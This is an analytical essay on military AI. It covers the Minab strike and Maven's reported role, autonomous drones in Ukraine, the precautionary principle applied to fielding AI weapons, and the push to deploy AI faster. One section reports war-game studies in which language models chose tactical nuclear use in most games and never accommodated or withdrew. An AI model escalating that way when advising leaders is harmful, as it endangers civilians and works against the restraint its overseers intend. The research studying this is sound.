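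AI's part in the strike is much less clear. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It combines intelligence feeds, suggests targets and helps plan attacks. The system uses Anthropic's language model Claude to scan and summarise documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti's sources, in March, blamed the people who had compiled the target lists over many years. Later reports gave AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Pentagon investigators had found four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian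 School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays that finding, but its headline mentions only AI.

These accounts can all be true. Maven could have recommended the site because analysts had entered it as a base years earlier, and officers could then have trusted the recommendation too much. But the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and no public evidence shows that Claude introduced or repeated the error. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not know what role Claude played.

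Testing Maven more thoroughly before the war might not have saved the school, because software that handles a target database perfectly will still pass on a wrong entry. The warnings about old intelligence were more useful because they concerned the actual targets, but commanders could ignore them. A rule that kept a target with an expired file off the list until somebody produced a recent image would have shifted the burden of proof from whoever doubted the target to the officer who wanted to strike. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

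### Two reports from Ukraine

As far as anyone knows, people made or approved the decision to fire in Minab, but two reports from 2026 describe drones in Ukraine that chose their own targets. The earlier event was a 2024 trial near Bakhmut, which the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described to *New Scientist*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line to find and attack whatever was there. They had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. Piloted drones later found that the targets hit included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

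The story depends on the word of one manufacturer. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies it with "if true" and adds that Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Even if every detail is correct, the trial was not an accident, since the drones killed the kind of people their makers meant them to kill. It is also poor evidence of safety, because without video nobody could tell what the drones had mistaken for a target or whether they would have spared a farmer. A ministry that wanted proof that the drones could tell combatants from civilians would at least have had them record video.

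On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men, in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian investigators and drone experts believe people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was meant to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. On the way in, the drone hit a wall and exploded.

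The evidence that no pilot was involved is circumstantial but fairly strong. The drones had no antennas, and the group of about six flying that day sent no radio signals. Investigators found unencrypted Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage and said the code showed which kinds of object the drones had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. However, Meduza (2026) notes in *NYT*, a summary of Kramer's article, that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The analysis of its code also comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

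It is hard to call the deaths a targeting error, because the drone's operators sent it to a petrol station in a city, and local officials say Russia has been testing the drones on such sites. The software's known failure was flying the drone into a wall. Stricter trials could have caught this, but an armed force that tests weapons on petrol stations is unlikely to demand proof that the weapons spare civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) adds in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", so an inquiry would struggle to say who intended the deaths.

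### Language models in simulated crises

None of these cases involved a language model deciding whether to escalate a war. Researchers have studied that possibility in games, most recently in two papers from August 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* evaluates leading models in scenarios involving escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether a prompt in another language, with the cultural associations it carries, can make a model more restrained. This question arose partly because an influential earlier experiment used only English.

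*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis for more than 300 turns in all. According to *New Scientist*, they played 21 games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of them. All-out strategic attacks occurred, but rarely. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. Under severe pressure, the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

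All the players were models, so the games don't show whether human leaders would have escalated less. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared the two by giving a fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and having language models simulate similar teams. Their answers broadly agreed, but the models' choices could be more aggressive and shifted when details of the scenario changed. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which suggests that the models were poor stand-ins for particular people.

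In another 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each govern an invented country for 14 turns. Each turn, the copies chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from diplomacy to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios. All five escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict.

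Agreement between separate teams using different games makes it plausible that a model advising a commander would recommend escalation at some point, and that a small change in the briefing would alter its advice. That justifies testing any such adviser before a headquarters relies on it, but it doesn't provide a probability of war. A game designer decides which actions are available and what counts as winning, and nobody dies if the player is reckless. The models may also have recognised the exercise as a game. In a real crisis, a model's recommendation would go through staff officers and political leaders, who might reject it or might be too rushed to do so. A game without those people can't show which would happen.

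The best-known real case is much older and involved a simpler machine. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Malvisi (2026), in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, recounts how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, broke protocol by refusing to report the alert as a confirmed strike. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more, and the alarm was indeed false. Petrov was a human check on the machine, but he succeeded by breaking procedure, which is a problem for anyone who would rely on procedure to make an AI warning system safe.

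### Errors, successes and comparisons that nobody can count

The public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and other near misses may still be secret. The known errors are a skewed sample, because whether an error becomes public depends on who died and who could investigate. The deaths of three allied airmen in 2003 led to a British inquiry and an American review, both published. The Pentagon did not publish the review of the deaths of the two labourers in Barisha, and Maven's part in killing them stayed hidden for about seven years.

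Secrecy can also prevent evidence from being gathered. After the Minab strike, Cohen reports, Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers. By early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Cohen's sources said that both could have gone ahead at once, and that the interviews could have helped commanders still launching strikes to avoid similar mistakes.

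Successes are at least as hard to see as errors. If Maven detects a playground beside a depot and a commander calls off the attack, there is no damage or casualties for outsiders to count. An army could publish such cases, but it would have to reveal how it selects targets, and outsiders would reasonably suspect it of choosing the flattering ones.

There is also no reliable total to compare the errors with. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, according to a White House count that the Arms Control Association cites in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven supported almost all of the campaign's strikes, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Journalists have documented damage to civilian buildings other than the wrongly chosen school, and nobody outside the military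 can say how many of those strikes were mistakes. The error rate would be low if the school were the only mistake among the 13,000 targets. For the earlier wars in Iraq and Syria, even the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified.

Shabibi tried to address this by studying Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven arrived, but the American government had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year, and strikes became more frequent, so the rise could have had other causes.

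Direct comparisons of military AI with people are rare. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and the Air Force Times repeated after the Minab strike, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The system has changed since then, and the figures cover only object recognition, which is one step towards a strike. They also don't account for the number of targets. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, and analysts without software would probably have produced far fewer. If they had chosen 3,000 targets and got 2 per cent wrong, the result would have been 60 mistaken strikes. An error rate of 1 per cent across 13,000 targets would result in 130. Nobody has published either error rate for the Iran war.

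## Is precaution a sound rule when probabilities are unknown?

A ministry that has no reliable error rate for a new system still has to decide whether to field it. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing without probabilities, and some philosophers think the precautionary principle is one of them. Critics answer that a strict precautionary rule forbids every option, or that it contradicts other things reasonable people believe about choice.

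### One air-defence system and three rules

Suppose an army could install an AI air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles and drones without waiting for a human order. If the system is reliable, ten people will die over the coming year, because a few attacks will get through. If it fails in an unforeseen way, perhaps by mistaking airliners for missiles, 400 people will die. The army could instead allow the system to fire only inside a zone closed to civil aircraft. Then 40 people will die if the system is reliable and 90 if it fails. Or the army could rely on older equipment with human crews, and 70 people will die either way.

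| Choice | Deaths if reliable | Deaths if it fails | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field now | 10 | 400 | 400 | 330 |
| Field with limits | 40 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Hold back | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

A minister who follows the worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, looks only at the worst outcome of each choice and picks the least bad. She holds the system back because the worst outcome of doing so is 70 deaths, compared with 400 and 90 for the other two choices.

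Regret is the gap between the outcome of a choice and the best outcome any choice could have achieved in the same circumstances. If the system is reliable, fielding it now would have been best, so the regret is 30 for fielding with limits and 60 for holding back. If the system fails, holding back would have been best, so the regret is 330 for fielding now and 20 for fielding with limits. A minister who wants to minimise her largest possible regret therefore fields the system with limits.

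The third rule is to minimise expected deaths, which requires a probability. Let *q* be the chance of an unforeseen failure. Expected deaths are 10 + 390*q* for fielding now, 40 + 50*q* for fielding with limits and 70 for holding back. Fielding now gives the fewest expected deaths when *q* is below 30/340, or about 9 per cent. Fielding with limits gives the fewest between that point and 60 per cent, and holding back gives the fewest above 60 per cent.

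She may not need an exact value for *q*. If she is confident that it lies between 15 and 50 per cent, she should choose the limits, because they give the lowest expected toll throughout that range. Comparing expected tolls fails to settle her choice only if her range includes one of the cut-offs, as a range from 2 to 30 per cent does.

Defenders of precaution disagree about which rule it requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson takes the worst-case rule to be the precautionary one, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The two rules give different answers in this case, and Steel objects that a principle meant to guide policy can't be identical to both. The worst-case rule also ignores how many lives the system would save if it worked. If the older equipment let 89 people die instead of 70, a minister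 who followed the rule would still hold the system back, giving up 49 lives if it is reliable to save one if it fails.

### When holding back is dangerous too

At a base under missile attack, where the older equipment is nearly useless, holding the system back would lead to 300 deaths in either case. The other death tolls would stay the same.

| Choice | Deaths if reliable | Deaths if it fails | Worst case | Largest regret |
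|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field now | 10 | 400 | 400 | 310 |
| Field with limits | 40 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Hold back | 300 | 300 | 300 | 290 |

Fielding with limits would now lead to fewer deaths than holding back whether or not the software fails, so none of the three rules favours holding back. Compared with fielding with limits, fielding now still has a higher worst-case death toll and a slightly larger maximum regret, but its expected toll is higher only if the chance of failure is above about 74 per cent. If the army could not impose limits, a minister who followed the worst-case rule would leave the base almost undefended, even if she thought the system would probably work.

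In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all". The version he attacks requires the state to regulate any activity that might endanger people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost, subject only to a minimal test of scientific plausibility. But regulation can also cause deaths. Long drug trials keep dangerous medicines off the market but also delay good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. In another of his examples, US Navy exercises may harm marine mammals, but suspending them might leave the navy less prepared. Since each course carries some plausible risk of serious harm, the principle forbids them all, including doing nothing.

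*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* describes Sunstein's target as a hypothetical version of the principle, and few governments have written such a strict version into law. But Sunstein quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that where significant damage is possible and the science is uncertain, the principle bars an activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur. In the case of the base under attack, that rule would bar fielding the system and, if also applied to inaction, would bar leaving the base undefended.

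Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. This bias could easily affect judgments about military AI, because a bombed school makes the news and a strike that somebody called off usually does not. An army under fire may have the opposite bias, focusing on incoming missiles and overlooking the risk of shooting down an airliner. These are reasons to list the dangers of both using and not using a system before applying any rule, and they would hold even if the principle were coherent.

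Sunstein accepts the weak version as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before spending money. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a way to shift the burden of proof and make firms research the dangers of their products. On that reading, a prohibition lasts only until the proponent produces good enough evidence. This answers the objection that the principle forbids everything permanently, but a military base still needs a defence while engineers test the system.

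The objection works against any rule that rejects an option merely because it could cause serious harm, but the options aren't necessarily equally bad. Every choice in the second table leads to deaths, and one is still plainly better than holding back.

### Peterson's contradiction

Sunstein objects that the strong principle gives contradictory instructions. The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that even much weaker versions contradict other requirements of rational choice. He concludes that no version can reasonably apply to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. In his proof, "fatal" only marks outcomes bad enough to call for precaution, so the conclusion does not automatically rule out precaution for every weapon.

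Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the premises of Peterson's more general proof. It assumes that people can say which outcomes are more likely without putting numbers on them. The premises are roughly these:

1. If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to end in catastrophe, choose the other, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
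2. If the odds among the ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for it.
3. If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
4. Preferences cover every pair of options and do not run in circles.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four premises. The conflict is mainly between the first two, as an invented case shows. An early-warning system has a cautious setting and a sensitive one. Either could lead to an accidental war, a late warning of a real attack or a timely one. The sensitive setting doubles the chance of accidental war but also makes a timely warning more likely. If doubling counts as "sufficiently more likely", the first premise requires the cautious setting. But anyone who accepts trade-offs will agree that a large enough increase in the chance of a timely warning would make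 the sensitive setting acceptable. The sensitive setting would then be both forbidden and acceptable.

One of Boyer-Kassem's three objections is that the first premise compares only the most likely catastrophe under each option. He imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan has a single scenario that kills the team, with a 10 per cent chance, while another has eight such scenarios, each with a 4 per cent chance. The premise compares 10 with 4 and favours the second plan, which is about three times as dangerous and which no sensible defender of precaution would choose.

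Boyer-Kassem also objects that the second premise of Peterson's proof begs the question. People who believe in precaution think some outcomes are so bad that ordinary benefits can't make up for them, so they would reject a premise that lets the two offset each other. The proof also assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, although precaution may matter most when nobody can write one, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to destroy the ozone layer. AI systems that fail in ways no engineer has listed would be another example. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, defended his result, and Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by his criticisms.

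Later work has repaired much of the proof. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, derives a contradiction from weaker versions of the first two premises alone. His precautionary premise covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome, so the nuclear-plant example does not affect it. His trade-off premise requires just one pair of options in which the likelier catastrophe is acceptable. He doesn't assume that people can compare all outcomes in value or likelihood. Stewart doubts that precaution has any interesting application if nobody can say, even provisionally, what the outcomes might be. That seems a fair reply to the point about incomplete lists, because a minister who can't describe a danger at all can't say which option avoids it.

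A ministry therefore can't both refuse every sizeable increase in the chance of catastrophe and accept one when the benefit is large enough. It has to give up one of these policies, at least in some cases. States that keep nuclear weapons on alert have already given up the first, since they accept some chance of an accidental war for the sake of deterrence.

Defenders of precaution usually try to allow trade-offs by exempting small risks. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that the two obvious exemptions create problems. One is to overlook small differences in risk. Suppose a ministry overlooks any increase of less than one in 10,000 in the yearly chance of accidental war. Engineers then upgrade a system 20 times, and each upgrade raises that chance by one in 20,000 and adds some military benefit. The ministry prefers each version to the one before.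 But by the end the chance has risen by one in 1,000, which is too much to overlook, so the ministry also prefers the original to the final version, which makes its preferences circular.

The other exemption ignores any risk below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in 1,000 and ten programme offices each field a system with a one in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Every system passes, although together they carry a risk of about one in 200. According to Stefánsson, a planner could avoid this only by assessing at once everything she will ever consider, which he calls infeasible. Defence ministries usually approve systems one programme at a time, so they face this problem in practice.

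Stewart suggests a compromise that uses what the ministry knows about the probabilities. The ministry first discards any option that never has the best expected result within the plausible range, then chooses the remaining option with the best worst-case expected result. If the chance of failure in the first table is between 2 and 30 per cent, holding back never has the lowest expected toll, so the ministry discards it. At 30 per cent, the expected toll is 127 for fielding now and 55 for fielding with limits, so the ministry chooses the limits. If it can't exclude any probability from 0 to 100 per cent, all three options remain and the rule gives the same answer as maximin, which is to hold back. The same rule can therefore lead to a less cautious choice as the ministry learns more about the chance of failure.

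Caution might have a place even when the probabilities are known. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes pessimism about unclear probabilities from the view that bad outcomes deserve extra attention whether or not the probabilities are clear. According to Stewart, she favours the second as the foundation for worst-case arguments. Suppose a minister weights a failure at twice its probability. In the first table, she would then switch from fielding now to fielding with limits at a 4.4 per cent chance of failure instead of 8.8. Better testing would not remove her case for caution, because she would give failure extra weight even if she knew its probability.

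### Gardiner's restriction to Rawls's conditions

Nobody should use the worst-case rule for everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option worth 7 or 6 and an option worth 15 or 5. The rule favours the first, even if the second is 99 per cent certain to be worth 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions. He took them from John Rawls, who had asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The conditions are:

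- Nobody can know the probabilities, or the knowledge is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The guaranteed minimum must itself be acceptable. Buying insurance is Gardiner's everyday example: the premium is bearable, and losing the house is not.

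The air-defence example doesn't meet these conditions in either version, so Gardiner's principle doesn't require the army to hold back. In the first table, fielding with limits could save 30 lives compared with holding back, and few ministers would say they cared little about that. To meet the conditions, a minister would also have to consider 90 deaths unacceptable and 70 acceptable. In the second table, the guaranteed minimum is 300 deaths, which nobody would accept while a better option was available.

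A principle that applies only when the cautious option is acceptable answers Sunstein's objection, because it will not forbid that option too. It also avoids Peterson's contradiction in the cases it covers, because people who care little about extra gains have no reason to run a greater risk of catastrophe to get them. Stefánsson's results don't apply where nobody can compare likelihoods at all, which may be true of some of Gardiner's cases.

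Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any rule would recommend a precaution that requires little sacrifice and prevents a possible catastrophe, but this doesn't help us decide what to do when the precaution requires a large sacrifice. He thinks Gardiner has avoided incoherence but made the principle trivial. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule captures precaution, and that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions better. The charge of triviality is probably right as philosophy, but it matters less to a ministry, because officials under pressure to automate can get easy decisions wrong, and four questions that identify such decisions are useful to them.

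### Steel's test for precautions

Steel wants a principle that also covers expensive precautions. He requires the response to be proportionate to the threat, which for him means it must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires the ministry to choose the least costly of the consistent precautions.

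Suppose a ministry adopts the version "do not choose an option if credible evidence indicates that it could kill more than 200 people". In the first table, this excludes fielding now. Holding back and fielding with limits are both consistent, and which is more efficient depends on what the ministry wants to minimize. If it wants to minimize lives lost when the system works, fielding with limits is more efficient, with 40 deaths against 70. In the second table, the rule also excludes holding back, so only fielding with limits remains. The ministry gets an answer in both cases, whereas Sunstein's version would have given none.

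The test can also show that the principle cannot justify a particular action. Steel's example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq: if no version of the principle could consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, the principle could not justify one. An argument for rushing an AI weapon into service because a rival might otherwise gain a decisive lead has the same form. It is precautionary because nobody knows how likely such a lead is. If rushing could also start a war by accident, a version of the principle that recommends rushing may also recommend against it.

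Steel considers two other replies to Sunstein weaker. One would apply precaution only to dangers that meet a minimum standard of evidence. But the principle still contradicts itself whenever the precaution's own dangers also meet that standard, as they would if missiles were already landing on a base. For military AI, the standard might even favour the less cautious side, because there is little advance evidence of a failure that nobody has foreseen.

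Others say that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a regulator can put less weight on the harm of withholding something. Steel answers that regulation is an action by the state. This answer is less convincing when a ministry is deciding about its own weapon, because holding the weapon back is much closer to an omission than banning somebody else's pesticide is. A ministry might reasonably think it worse to shoot down an airliner than to let the same number of people die in an enemy attack. But it sent soldiers to the base and owes them protection, so the distinction can't justify ignoring their deaths.

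Steel's consistency test answers Sunstein's objection, and his principle isn't trivial, because it can require real sacrifices. Peterson's argument is harder for him to answer. According to Stefánsson, Steel admits that Peterson's precautionary premise follows from his own interpretation, but rejects the trade-off premise because he thinks nobody can say, without being arbitrary, exactly how much benefit offsets a given rise in the chance of catastrophe. Stewart's proof doesn't need an exact offset, so this reply loses most of its force. Steel told Stefánsson that he reads the newer results as showing which principles of standard decision theory a defender of precaution has to reject. That position is coherent, but if a ministry adopts it, its own cost-benefit analysts may see its choices as inconsistent.

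Somebody must also choose the threshold used in the tests. If limits are impossible in the example of the base under attack, a threshold of 200 deaths excludes both remaining options. A threshold of 350 excludes only fielding the system now, so the army holds back. Holding back has the lower expected death toll only if failure is more than 74 per cent likely. A threshold of 500 excludes neither option. Steel says the choice should depend on the case and should avoid versions of the principle that uncertainty could paralyse. That advice rules out the threshold of 200 here but does not decide between 350 and 500.

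### Which defence uses meet Gardiner's conditions

The worst-case rule applies most clearly to letting software launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Nobody has the data to estimate the chance of a mistaken launch. The outcome would be unacceptable, and the Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows that it is a realistic possibility. The state gains mainly speed, and if its submarines would survive a first strike, it can wait for a human decision and lose very little. A state with a few vulnerable missiles could argue that waiting might leave it unable to retaliate and so invite an attack. If that is true, keeping the decision with humans doesn't guarantee that state an acceptable outcome, and Gardiner's conditions no longer clearly hold.

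A language model that advises leaders during a nuclear crisis probably meets the conditions too. Such models have often escalated in simulated crises, but the simulations don't establish the probability of escalation in a real one. Staff officers can give the same kind of advice, so leaders lose little by not using the model. A model that only translates messages or searches documents is different, because the likely gains are larger and people can check much of its work.

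It is harder to say whether the worst-case rule suits cyber weapons that spread by themselves. Engineers can't test one against every hospital and power station it might reach, and its makers may be unable to recall it. Whether a ministry would lose much by holding it back depends on the alternatives. If a tool confined to one enemy network would do nearly as well, the rule is reasonable. If the self-spreading weapon is the only way to stop an attack on the country's own hospitals, the ministry would lose a lot by holding it back, so the rule's second condition fails.

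Missile defence at a base under fire does not qualify, for the reasons in the second table. Software that forecasts which spare parts will fail does not qualify either, because its mistakes do little harm. For these uses, a ministry should compare expected harms, using a range of probabilities if it has no single figure. How much harm delay does in such cases is an empirical question.

Software that recommends targets in a city is the hardest case, because the answer depends on whose gains and losses count. Estimates of its error rate may be very unreliable, and an attack on a crowded building is a realistic and unacceptable outcome. But commanders care a great deal about finding targets faster, so the second condition fails for them. It may well hold for a family living near a possible target, because they would suffer from the errors and might gain nothing from the speed. Unlike a defence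 minister, Rawls's choosers do not know which of these people they will turn out to be. If the minister imagined that she might be either a soldier waiting for support or a parent in the building next to the target, she might still want the software, but probably with limits on where the army could use it.

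## Does holding back military AI also cost lives?

The death tolls in the air-defence example were invented, including those from holding the system back. People who want armed forces to adopt AI quickly think holding back does serious harm in practice. A state owes its people protection and can't choose when an enemy will attack. While a ministry runs more trials, its soldiers keep fighting with older equipment and tired human judgement, which also kill people by mistake. Engineers eventually learn very little from the trials, because no test range contains an enemy who is trying to win. On this view, a ministry that delays a useful system is choosing to let some people die, so it should have to justify the delay.

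The argument that holding back military AI costs lives combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that delay exposes a state's own soldiers and citizens to harm that AI could prevent. The second is that a rival who moves faster will gain a decisive advantage. The third, made by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is that machines could eventually spare more civilians in the war zone than frightened or angry soldiers do.

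### The January 2026 memorandum

The American government has made the security case its policy. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, sent commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk.

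Hegseth applied the comparison to very different systems. The strategy's seven lead projects include AI agents for office work and a project called Agent Network, whose agents would help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. The balance of risks is unlikely to be the same for both. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to make this a primary criterion for buying models. Unless a vendor gives the department early access, testers will have less than a month with each model.

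The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" for officials to eliminate, alongside contracting, hiring and data-sharing rules. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth gave a speech about the strategy in Texas three days after the memorandum, according to the dates in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). According to the official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", and he told anyone who wanted to block progress to work somewhere else.

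These instructions shift the burden of proof onto whoever would delay a system. Hegseth did this explicitly for data by requiring any official who refuses a data request from the department's AI office to justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days. The shift is less direct for testing, since he did not abolish trials and the board cannot waive a statute. But suppose a tester has inconclusive results for a targeting model and wants three more months. If only department policy requires those trials, the board can waive them and the model goes into service. To stop it, the tester would need evidence that the model is dangerous, which she had wanted the three months to collect.

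In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of American military interventions, object that the strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology and not by whether it works. They are mostly right. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on the speed of deployment. He also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions, so the strategy does give results some weight, but the public text contains no request to count errors.

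### Drones and air defence in Ukraine

The best evidence that delay can lead to deaths comes from Ukraine, where both armies use radio noise to jam the link between a drone and its pilot. With AI guidance, a pilot can pick a target and let software steer the drone for the last stretch, when jamming is often worst. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot, Mex, who said that without the software his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

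CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs between one and two drones for each hit instead of about seven. The gain may be smaller, because the starting figure is uncertain. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that in 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually flown drones at 30 to 50 per cent and predicted about 80 per cent with AI. That would roughly halve the number of drones needed.

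Ukrainian units have acted as if the gain were real. A defence source told Janes (2026) that the units had fired more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months, most of which used AI for guidance and targeting.

Hits on Russian vehicles are only indirect evidence about Ukrainian lives. A unit that needs fewer launches probably spends less time exposed, and a destroyed tank can no longer shell troops, but none of these sources estimates how many soldiers the software saved. Robots also save lives without much AI. *In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine is shifting front-line duties from soldiers to land drones. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people steered those robots remotely, so the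 attack is better evidence for remote control than for autonomy.

Air defence protects people more directly. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv that fire at jet drones on their final approach. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of Russia's jet drones by late September. Zoria doesn't say how much of that rate is due to AI, but if it were ten percentage points, AI would be stopping ten more jet drones in every hundred. Against slower, propeller-driven drones, StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Drone AI Terminal Guidance* (2026) reports that one AI-guided interceptor makes a kill nearly every time, but it gives no exact rate.

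The interceptor's developers trained its guidance on more than 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions. This supports the argument that engineers learn things from use that they can't learn from trials, since no test range could have produced that many real attacks. But engineers can only learn this way if there are records, and the quadcopters in the reported Bakhmut trial kept none.

Ukraine also moved more gradually than the word "speed" suggests. CSIS found that technical problems, such as sensors failing in bad weather and difficulty tracking camouflaged targets, forced the army to take small steps. It automated navigation and target tracking first and, at least until the end of 2024, left the decision to attack to people. Ukraine had as strong a reason as any country to skip stages, yet much of its gain came from narrow functions that engineers could check one at a time.

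### Arkin's case for calmer machines

A soldier at a checkpoint who can't tell whether an approaching car carries a bomb may shoot to save his own life. A robot could wait, because if it guessed wrong, its owners would lose only a machine. This is Arkin's central point in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He adds that robots need not feel fear or anger, could combine data from more sensors than a person can follow, and might report abuses by the soldiers beside them. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already expect. Arkin argues that if robots came to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

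There is good evidence that human soldiers commit abuses and make mistakes in war. When US Army researchers surveyed troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and the angriest soldiers were nearly twice as likely to do so as the calmest. Arkin also cites the crew of the *Vincennes* as an example of human error. The Patriot batteries of 2003 are a counterexample, because their error began in the software.

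The evidence about machines is much weaker. Arkin's own evidence came from a prototype he had tested in simulation, and he called the work "baby-steps". The Maven figures published in 2024 showed human analysts doing better, though the figures are old. A robot without fear can still mistake a tractor for a tank. Its restraint also depends on its owners. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia could not feel anger, but people had sent it to a petrol station.

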